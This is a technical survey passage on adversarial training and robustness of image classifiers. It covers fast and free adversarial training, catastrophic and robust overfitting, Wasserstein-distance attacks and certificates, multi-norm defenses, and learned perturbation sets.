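Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, avoided the extra passes by taking both gradients from the same backward pass. The program uses one to update the weights and the other to update the attack. Done once per minibatch, this would give each image only a single attack step, so the program repeats every minibatch m times in a row:

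1. It runs the network forward and backward on the altered images x + δ and obtains both gradients.
2. It updates the weights.
3. It moves δ by a full step, ε · sign(gradient), and cuts off any value that exceeds ε.

Each minibatch starts from the previous one's final δ. To keep the total amount of training the same, the program makes 1/m of the usual number of passes through the data.

With eight repeats (m = 8), a CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack at a radius of 8/255 was 46.3%, compared with 45.5% for the PGD-trained network. On unaltered images its accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% for the PGD-trained network. With two repeats, accuracy under attack fell to 33.4%, while increasing the number of repeats lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

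On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four graphics cards. At a radius of 2/255, a ResNet-50 had 43.4% accuracy under PGD and classified 64.4% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 76.0% after ordinary training. The method had a clearer disadvantage at 4/255, where it reached 31.8% under attack, while training with two PGD steps reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long.

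### One attack step from a random start

Free training was still slow compared with the best ordinary training. Entrants in DAWNBench, a competition for fast and inexpensive training, could train CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes and ImageNet classifiers in hours. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to match those times by training with FGSM, an early attack known to be weak. Most researchers had given up on training with FGSM because the resulting networks resisted it but not PGD.

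Wong and colleagues pointed out that free training differs little from FGSM training. The main difference is that each attack starts from the changes left over from the previous minibatch and not from the unaltered image. Those changes were made for other images, so they are unlikely to be a good starting point for the new ones. The group suspected that any starting point other than zero would help, and used a random one:

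- Draw each value of δ at random between −ε and ε.
- Add α · sign(∇L), with the gradient taken at x + δ.
- Cut off any value of δ outside the range from −ε to ε.
- Update the weights on x + δ.

This takes two forward and backward passes per minibatch, twice as many as ordinary training.

The result depends heavily on the step size α. With α = ε, many pixel values stop short of the edge of the allowed range, and the attack is weaker than it could be. Raising α to 1.25ε, or 10/255, improved the result. At α = 2ε, every value lands on the edge wherever it started, and the method failed completely.

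The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The last two rows are earlier published accuracies, measured on a larger network and with a weaker attack.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
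| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Free, m = 8, with DAWNBench techniques | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 min |
| Seven-step PGD, with DAWNBench techniques | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |
| Free, m = 8, as first published | 86.0% | 46.3% | 13 hours |
| Seven-step PGD, as first published | 87.3% | 45.8% | 83 hours |

Wong and colleagues wrote that their method was as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 2017 PGD result, but PGD training with the same speedup techniques did nearly five points better.

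### Where the speed came from

The group borrowed two general techniques from the DAWNBench entries. A cyclic learning rate steadily raises the size of the weight updates from zero to a maximum and then lowers it back to zero, so a network needs tens of epochs (passes through the training data) instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers, which take less memory and which recent graphics cards process faster.

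With both techniques, the group measured how long each method needs to reach 45% accuracy against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM training took 15 epochs and about 6 minutes. Free training took 80 epochs and seven-step PGD training took 10, but both needed about 17 minutes. The original code for PGD training took 83 hours on the same graphics card.

Most of the speedup therefore came from changes unrelated to the attack. Using fewer epochs made PGD training 20 times faster, and a smaller network and faster arithmetic made it another 14 times faster, for a total of about 280. Replacing PGD with FGSM then sped up training by a further factor of less than three.

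On ImageNet, the group also trained for 15 epochs, first on small images and then on larger ones. Each run took 12 hours on four graphics cards.

| ℓ∞ radius | Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM, random start | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 hours |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 hours |
| 4/255 | FGSM, random start | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours |
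| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 hours |

Both methods have about the same accuracy under attack, but free training is three to five percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs. Mixed precision alone would have cut free training's training time to 39 hours.

Since a weak attack during training could produce a network that only looks robust, Wong and colleagues also ran an exact verifier on two small MNIST networks, one trained with FGSM and one with 40-step PGD, both at a radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved 96.8% of the test digits safe for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The convex bound had certified 94.2% for a network of the same design that Wong and Kolter trained for provable robustness. Adversarial training can evidently produce robust networks, even with FGSM, but proving this required a separate verifier. The verification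 problem was too large to solve at a radius of 0.3 or for any network trained on larger images.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Two rows of the CIFAR-10 table end at 0.0% because the networks in those runs become fairly robust at first, then lose all robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. In one run recorded by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 of 30, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become very good at classifying FGSM examples, but FGSM no longer found the worst changes in the norm ball.

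The collapse looks like a sudden improvement under the training attack, but it affects training images as well as test images, so a stronger attack on a few training images reveals it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one minibatch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy dropped. This partly rescued FGSM training without a random start, which reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD but only 71.1% on unaltered images.

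### The dispute over the random start

Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM without a random start changes every pixel value by exactly ε, up or down, so the network learns to resist only changes of that size. A random start also produces smaller changes, which exposes the network to the whole norm ball. In support, they found that PGD attacks more often changed pixel values by less than ε when the network had collapsed.

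Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying ten-step PGD training so that it changed every pixel by exactly ε or −ε. The resulting network kept 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. It should have been weaker if variety in the changes mattered.

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the change shorter. When a random start of up to ε in each value is followed by a step of size α, the typical ℓ2 length of the final change is at most

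√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

where d is the number of pixel values. Plain FGSM always gives √d · ε. At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the formula gives 0.89 times that length, as if FGSM had used a step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. At α = 2ε it gives the full length again, and that is the setting at which the random start stopped helping.

Step length matters because FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the error grows with the length of the step. A shorter step without a random start should therefore work equally well, and it did. With training stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, and FGSM with a random start reached 45.6%. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%.

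The two experiments are good evidence that the random start is unnecessary at this radius. The random start also doesn't prevent collapse at larger radii. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero. Free training also collapsed, at a larger radius.

### Gradient alignment

If the loss were linear inside the norm ball, its gradient would be the same everywhere there and FGSM would find the worst change in one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over images. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse around epoch 23, gradient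 alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise, and its weights kept growing while the other filters' weights did not. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters. They also proved that a wide one-layer network with random weights starts with an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why FGSM training works in the early epochs.

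Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · ( 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) )

Here η is random noise within the norm ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the method with others on CIFAR-10, without early stopping. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Training method | Unaltered images, 8/255 | Under PGD, 8/255 | Unaltered images, 16/255 | Under PGD, 16/255 |
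|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius tested, up to 32/255. But its penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. Two-step PGD takes only about one and a half times as much computation as FGSM and did slightly better at 8/255, so GradAlign is useful mainly at large radii, where two-step PGD becomes unreliable.

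On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 even for plain FGSM, so neither the random start nor GradAlign was needed at the two radii used in earlier work. At 6/255, FGSM with the random start fell to 0.1% accuracy under PGD after about three epochs, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. This harm from the random start contradicts the CIFAR-10 results, but it comes from a single run, because repeating ImageNet training with different random seeds would have taken too much computation.

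Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, first simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's output scores instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then dropped the alignment and kept only the noise, adding it to the image instead of counting it as part of the attack. They report that this avoids the collapse at large radii without extra computation. If so, random noise can help even without shortening the attack, and the explanation from 2020 is incomplete.

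### Robust overfitting

A second problem appears even with a strong training attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can become less robust on test images as training continues. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so the standard practice is to train for as long as possible. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error (the error on test images under a PGD attack) dropped to 43.2% just after epoch 100, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its previous value. It then rose to 51.4% by epoch 200, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

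| Dataset | Threat model | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published network, and the final error varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so someone who monitored only ordinary accuracy would not notice the problem.

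Keeping the network from the best epoch instead of the last one is enough to avoid the loss. Rice and colleagues argued that this step, called early stopping, matches the gains of virtually all the recent improvements on PGD training. Their direct evidence comes from TRADES, which had the best published results on several benchmarks. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, using a network saved soon after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 42.3% against the same attack, so the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped.

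Choosing the best epoch on the test set gives early stopping an unfair advantage. The group therefore repeated the experiment on a smaller network and chose the epoch using 1,000 images held out from the training set. The robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the epoch that was best on the test set, so early stopping helps even when the epoch is chosen without the test set.

They also tried other standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, each with its best setting:

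| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images, labeled by a classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

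No other remedy, used alone, clearly beat early stopping. Extra images helped a great deal when combined with early stopping, but the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting, and their best results were worse. Wider networks had lower robust test errors, but at every width the error rose again late in training.

After catastrophic overfitting, PGD defeats the network even on training images, whereas in robust overfitting the network still withstands PGD on training images but does worse and worse on new ones. Robust overfitting can also occur without a catastrophic collapse. Rice and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and a step of 7/255, short enough to avoid a collapse, and its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented the collapse in runs of up to 200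 epochs, but longer training slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

This also partly explains why fast training succeeds. With a long schedule, the recommended step of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic collapse, even with a random start. A short cyclic schedule ends before either kind of overfitting begins, if the number of epochs is well chosen.

### Empirical robustness in 2025 and 2026

Catastrophic overfitting is still a standard problem for fast methods. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a new fast training method, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for comparing how well other methods avoid the problem. Free training also remains in use, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relied on it to produce robust networks with less computation than PGD training.

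In 2020, more data was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping, and it has since become a main way to raise accuracy under attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research that trained CIFAR-10 networks on large sets of generated images. Accuracy under attack rose with the size of the network and the dataset, but the results suggest a ceiling near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

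On ImageNet, larger networks generally keep more accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, according to the same summary. Earlier results with free training followed the same pattern on a small scale. At a radius of 4/255, accuracy under PGD was 31.8% with 50 layers, 34.3% with 101 and 36.0% with 152.

None of these figures is proven, and a better attack can lower any of them. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced PGD with AutoAttack, now the usual test, their GradAlign network's accuracy at 16/255 fell from 28.9% to 20.6%. Certified networks can overfit too, but their certificates remain valid.

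Attacks may also go outside the norm ball. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image classifiers against changes of unlimited size, such as patterned masks laid over the picture, pasted objects and shifts in artistic style. Attacks succeeded less often against larger models. Against the most robust model, a version of DINOv2 (which is trained on unlabeled images), attacks still succeeded on about 10% of the images it had classified correctly.

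Three ResNet-50 classifiers fine-tuned on masked images generalized to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colors. Six people classified masked photographs from ten classes with more than 93% accuracy, even when the masks were nearly half opaque.

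## Perturbations that norm balls miss: Wasserstein distance and learned sets

Almost every method described so far defends against perturbations within a norm ball. At the end of their first paper on provable defenses, Wong and Kolter acknowledged that researchers would have to characterize attacks beyond simple norm bounds. They expected the perturbations a classifier should withstand to form highly non-convex sets, which would be difficult for their method to handle because it relies on convex sets.

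A larger norm ball doesn't solve the problem. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that moving an MNIST digit by 5% of the image's width, less than two pixels, changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 5.2 on average. People barely notice such a shift, but an ℓ2 ball of that size also lets an attacker switch 27 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke. The altered digits that Tramèr and colleagues showed to people had the same problem at a large ℓ∞ radius. Norm balls treat each pixel as independent, while shifts, rotations and blur change neighboring pixels together.

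Kolter's group tried three other ways to define the perturbation set: measuring how far brightness moves across the image, combining several norm balls, and learning the set from examples.

### The cost of moving brightness

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treated an image as a pile of mass. They scaled the brightness of the pixels so that it adds up to 1. A transport plan Π lists how much mass moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit, here the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns image x into image y:

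d(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

The plan must take exactly xᵢ from each pixel i and deliver exactly yⱼ to each pixel j. A radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel or 5% by two. In color images, mass can move only within a color channel.

Wong and colleagues illustrated how Wasserstein distance differs from ℓ∞ with a six-pixel image, but the difference is clearer in a wider one, such as an image 28 pixels wide whose left half is white and right half is black.

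- Shifting the image one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black and another from black to white. The ℓ∞ size of this change is 1, the largest possible. Its Wasserstein distance is also 1, because the shift moves all the mass by one pixel.
- Making every white pixel 10% darker and every black pixel 10% lighter has an ℓ∞ size of only 0.1. But 10% of the mass has to travel 14 pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.4.

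The shift is ten times as large as the graying in ℓ∞ but smaller in Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance of a one-pixel shift is 1 at any image width, while that of the graying grows with the width.

### Projected Sinkhorn iterations

After each PGD step, the attack must project the result back onto the perturbation set. This is easy for an ℓ∞ ball. For a Wasserstein ball, it requires finding the allowed image z closest to the point w that the step reached, which means searching over transport plans. A plan for an MNIST digit has 784 × 784 entries, or about 615,000.

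Wong and colleagues simplified the search with an entropy penalty, which favors plans that spread mass over many routes:

(1/λ) · Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

Marco Cuturi had used such a penalty in 2013 to compute Wasserstein distances quickly with an older procedure, the Sinkhorn iteration. With the penalty, the best plan always has the form

Πᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · vⱼ

The program therefore needs only one number u for each pixel that sends mass, one number v for each pixel that receives it, and a single number ψ that acts as a price per unit of distance. For MNIST, that is 1,569 unknowns. The program starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

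1. It adjusts each u so that the plan takes the right amount of mass from each pixel of the original image.
2. It adjusts each v so that the mass arriving at each pixel matches the projected image, which itself depends on v through z = w − log(v)/λ.
3. It compares the cost of the plan with the radius ε, then raises ψ if the plan costs too much or lowers it if some of the budget remains.

To save more computation, the group let mass move only within a 5 × 5 window around each pixel, which reduced the transport plan to 25 entries per pixel. The projection then took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each for 100 CIFAR-10 images.

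The entropy penalty makes the projection approximate, so the result may not be the closest allowed image, though it still lies inside the Wasserstein ball. This can make the attack weaker than it should be, which turned out to be important.

### First results against ordinary and robust networks

On CIFAR-10, perturbations within a radius of 0.01 fooled an ordinary network on 25% of the images. The table gives accuracy at a radius of 0.1.

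| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Under the Wasserstein attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Convex bound for ℓ∞ changes of 2/255 | 66.3% | 61% |
| Adversarial training on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% |

The network trained on the convex bound lost little accuracy, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ changes. It was also smaller and much less accurate to begin with.

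On MNIST, the attack fooled an ordinary network on half of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Rounding every pixel to black or white, often seen as an easy defense on MNIST, helped only slightly. Adversarial training worked best, and the attack could not reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero.

Wong and colleagues also observed that the Wasserstein changes followed the shapes in the image, whereas ℓ∞ changes spread over the background as well.

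### Stronger attacks on the same defenses

Two groups showed in 2020 that the projected Sinkhorn attack was much too weak. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested its projection on two random vectors with a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 between them. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a point at a distance of exactly 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned points at distances between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy penalty. With a radius of 1.0, the vector was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the projection put it at a distance between 0.356 and 0.555. In an attack, each projection therefore pulled the perturbed image closer to the original than necessary.

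Wu and his co-authors removed the error by letting PGD change the transport plan instead of the image. Each row of the plan has to add up to the original brightness of one pixel, and the total transport cost has to stay within the budget. For any fixed penalty per unit of distance, the program can project each row separately. It finds the right penalty by bisection, usually in 15 rounds.

| Network without special training | Radius | Accuracy, projected Sinkhorn at its best setting | Accuracy, exact projection |
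|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% |

The ImageNet results come from only 100 photographs, but these were the first Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the exact attack was about as effective at a radius of 0.005 as the original attack was at 0.1.

The defenses were also weaker than they had seemed. A CIFAR-10 network that Wu and colleagues trained with projected Sinkhorn kept 41.2% accuracy at a radius of 0.005 against the stronger attacks. Wong and colleagues had reported 76% at a radius twenty times larger, so their figure reflects a weak attack more than a robust network. Training on a fast version of the new attack raised accuracy at 0.005 to 56.8%.

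Wu and colleagues also offered a different explanation for the changes that followed shapes in the image. These changes were evidently a side effect of the approximation, since the group's exact attacks moved only a few pixels and strengthening the entropy penalty reproduced the shapes.

Hu and his co-authors at Microsoft found two flaws in the threat model. One is that the Wasserstein distance compares images after scaling their total brightness to 1, so it ignores changes in total brightness. Dividing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 30 leaves the distance at zero, but doing this to the test set made the adversarially trained network misclassify 86% of it. The original attack did not exploit this flaw because it preserved total brightness, and Hu's group made preserving it a formal requirement.

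The other flaw was that the original attack clipped pixel values above 1 after the projection, which removes mass and can push an image outside the Wasserstein ball. This rarely happened with the original attack, which typically used less than half of its budget, but images from stronger attacks exceeded the budget by 50% on average. Hu and colleagues built the pixel limits into the projection, took larger steps, and followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. At a radius of about 0.26 on MNIST, the adversarially trained network was 91% accurate under the original attack and 8% under theirs.

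### Shifts, rotations and blur

The Wasserstein distance was attractive because it seemed to cover ordinary changes to an image. Hu's group tested whether it did by training networks against their stronger attack and then applying fixed shifts, rotations and blurs to images.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, Wasserstein training | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training |
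|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Wasserstein training clearly helped only against blur on CIFAR-10. In most other cases the ordinary network did better, partly because it was more accurate to begin with.

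One reason is that the radii are too small. Shifting an MNIST digit by 5% of the width gives an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0, and shifting it by 20% gives 4.2. The 5 × 5 window also rules out movement of more than two pixels. Another reason is that the ball is too broad. When a camera moves, neighboring pixels move in the same direction, but a Wasserstein attacker can move each bit of brightness in a different direction. Most of these perturbations look nothing like a shift, and defending against all of them takes up the network's capacity. Hu and his co-authors suggested requiring smooth movement, but the natural formulation is not convex and doesn't fit the projection method.

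### A certificate for Wasserstein distance

Part of Wong and Kolter's convex bound carries over to this distance. For a new perturbation set, the bound needs the maximum of a linear function over that set, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can compute. But it also needs lower and upper limits on the input to every ReLU, and these become useless. In a digit with as much brightness as 100 white pixels, moving all of one white pixel's brightness to its neighbor changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. Any pixel can therefore take almost any value within a small distance, but the pixels can't all do so at once, and intervals that treat them separately lose this restriction. Wong and colleagues concluded that certification would require fundamentally new techniques.

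Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoided intervals by adapting randomized smoothing. They described a change to an image as a set of flows between adjacent pixels. Suppose a row of three pixels has brightness 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and an attacker changes it to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A flow of 0.1 has crossed each of the two boundaries, so the total flow is 0.2, which equals the 0.1 of brightness moved times the two pixels it traveled. Levine and Feizi proved that, in general, the smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals their Wasserstein distance, if the distance between pixels is measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

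A Wasserstein attack is therefore an ℓ1 attack on the flows, and smoothing with Laplace noise already had an ℓ1 certificate. The noise here consists of random flows between neighboring pixels. If the top class has a share p of the vote, the certified radius is

(σ/4) · log( p / (1 − p) )

where σ sets the strength of the noise. The 4 includes an allowance for the straight-line distances that Wong and colleagues used. With σ = 0.01 and 99% of the vote, the radius is about 0.0115.

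Random flows also damage an image less than independent noise on every pixel does. Flows between pixels inside a patch leave the patch's total brightness unchanged, and only flows across its edge change it. For a patch of k × k pixels, the variance of the total is 4kσ² with random flows and k²σ² with independent noise, so large patches stay easier to recognize with random flows.

The certified radii are still tiny. On MNIST, the best median radius was 0.0132, so half of the test digits were classified correctly and certified against moving up to 1.3% of the brightness by one pixel. Converting an ordinary ℓ1 certificate gave at most 0.0062. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 0.000223. The certificates hold with 95% confidence.

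On MNIST, the median radius at which an attack fooled the smoothed network was about 100 times the median certified radius. Some of the gap comes from the weakness of the attack, which used projected Sinkhorn. Levine and Feizi called for better certificates and better attacks. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the same kind of smoothing to time series. The smoothing recovered some accuracy against small attacks but was not a reasonable defense at a radius of around 0.06.

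### Several norms at once

A less ambitious way to go beyond one norm ball is to combine several. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks against an attacker who can use any one of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, with respective radii of 0.3, 2.0 and 10 on MNIST.

None of these balls contains another. Changing every pixel by 0.3 is allowed in the ℓ∞ ball, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, which puts it outside the ℓ2 ball. Switching four pixels from black to white is allowed in the ℓ2 ball but not in the ℓ∞ ball, and switching ten is allowed only in the ℓ1 ball. A network that resists perturbations in one ball may therefore be vulnerable to those in another.

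Earlier methods ran a separate attack for each norm, then trained on the strongest result or on all of them. Maini and his co-authors merged the attacks into one. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient once.
2. It takes the best step for each norm. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step changes pixels in proportion to the gradient, and the ℓ1 step changes only the few pixels with the largest gradients.
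3. It pulls each of the three results back into its own ball.
4. It keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there.

The attack can therefore begin with an ℓ∞ step and finish with an ℓ1 step if that increases the loss more. Training on the resulting examples directly targets the worst case over all three balls, whereas training on separate attacks leaves the balance among the three unspecified.

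On MNIST, the network kept 58.4% accuracy when an image counted as correct only if it withstood all three attacks, compared with 42.1% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy against each norm alone is at least as high as the combined figure. The network of Mądry and colleagues, which had to resist only ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, was more than 89% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried. The attacks were different, so the 31-point gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by defending against the additional norms.

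The result is empirical and has no proof. Small shifts of a digit also remain uncovered, since their average ℓ2 length is 5.2, well above the radius of 2.0, and they change many pixels by far more than 0.3.

### Learning the allowed changes from pairs of images

Nobody has a formula for fog or for a lamp moving across a room, but photographs of the same scene before and after such a change are easy to collect. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes how to learn the perturbation set from these pairs.

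They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two main networks. The encoder receives an original image x and its altered version x̃ and compresses the difference between them into a short list of numbers, the latent code z. The generator g receives x and z and tries to reconstruct x̃. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also keeps the codes close to a Gaussian distribution, so that codes near the center stand for common changes. After training, the perturbation set consists of everything the generator can produce from codes of limited length:

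S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

The set is an ℓ2 ball in code space, but the generator can map it to a complicated, non-convex set of images. An attack follows the gradient with respect to the code z and shortens z whenever it leaves the ball. This projection takes almost no computation, unlike projection onto a Wasserstein ball.

Wong and Kolter required two properties of a good set:

- For every real pair, the set around x should contain an image very close to x̃. Otherwise, training would not cover the changes that actually occur.
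- If codes are drawn at random from the ball, the real altered image should be reasonably likely to result. The set of all possible images would pass the first test but fail this one, because real changes would be vanishingly rare in it.

They proved that a conditional variational autoencoder satisfies both properties if its training succeeds.

They tested the method on simple spatial transformations of digits, on common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images such as blur and fog, and on changes in lighting. The lighting experiments used photographs of indoor scenes lit from different directions, and the network had to identify the material at each point in the picture.

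In the CIFAR-10 experiments, norm-ball training gave little protection against other changes. Under attacks at three radii of the learned set, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks was 58.4%, 48.1% and 20.6% accurate, and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks was 60.2%, 50.7% and 23.6% accurate. Both classified about 90% of unaltered images correctly. Training on the learned set instead improved accuracy under these attacks and on images with non-adversarial corruptions.

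### What a certificate on a learned set covers

The learned set also allows certification by randomized smoothing. For a fixed image x, the generator and the classifier together form a base classifier that takes z as its input:

h(z) = f( g(z, x) )

Smoothing h with Gaussian noise gives a certified radius in code space. If that radius is at least ε, the vote is the same for every code in the ball. The code has far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. The guarantee covers changes such as a new light source, for which there is no useful ℓ2 certificate in pixel space.

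But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The first property requires only that the set contain an image close to the real altered photograph, and variational autoencoders tend to produce slightly blurred images. The real photograph therefore usually lies just outside the certified set, and even that small difference could change the network's prediction. Covering the real photograph would require an additional certificate in pixel space around the generated images.

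A learned set may leave out changes that are absent from the training pairs, so a generator trained on fog and blur gives no assurance about snow. The generator can also alter the content of an image, and the certificate would then require the classifier to keep a label that is no longer correct.

Another difficulty is that the vote around each code starts from the original image x. A deployed system receives only the altered photograph, without the original or the code, so it can't reproduce the vote that the proof describes. Levine and Feizi avoided this problem because flows add up. Applying random flows to an attacked image has the same effect as applying the attacker's flows and the random ones together to the original. Perturbations from a neural generator aren't guaranteed to combine this way.

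Norm balls avoid these difficulties because anyone can check whether an image lies inside one. Membership in a learned set depends on the weights of one generator, so two defenses are comparable only if researchers test them with the same generator. This supports Mangal and colleagues' argument that a norm ball is at least a requirement one can write down.

### Whether robust networks classify as people do

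A network that withstands every change in a norm ball may still sort images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet networks adversarially trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. The networks' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%.

The researchers chose two networks and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently put in the first class and the other confidently put in the second. They produced 1,008 such pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, and each picture received ten judgments.

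On pictures designed to make a given network disagree with another, that network's answers matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other participants matched those people's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people labeled the same way, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

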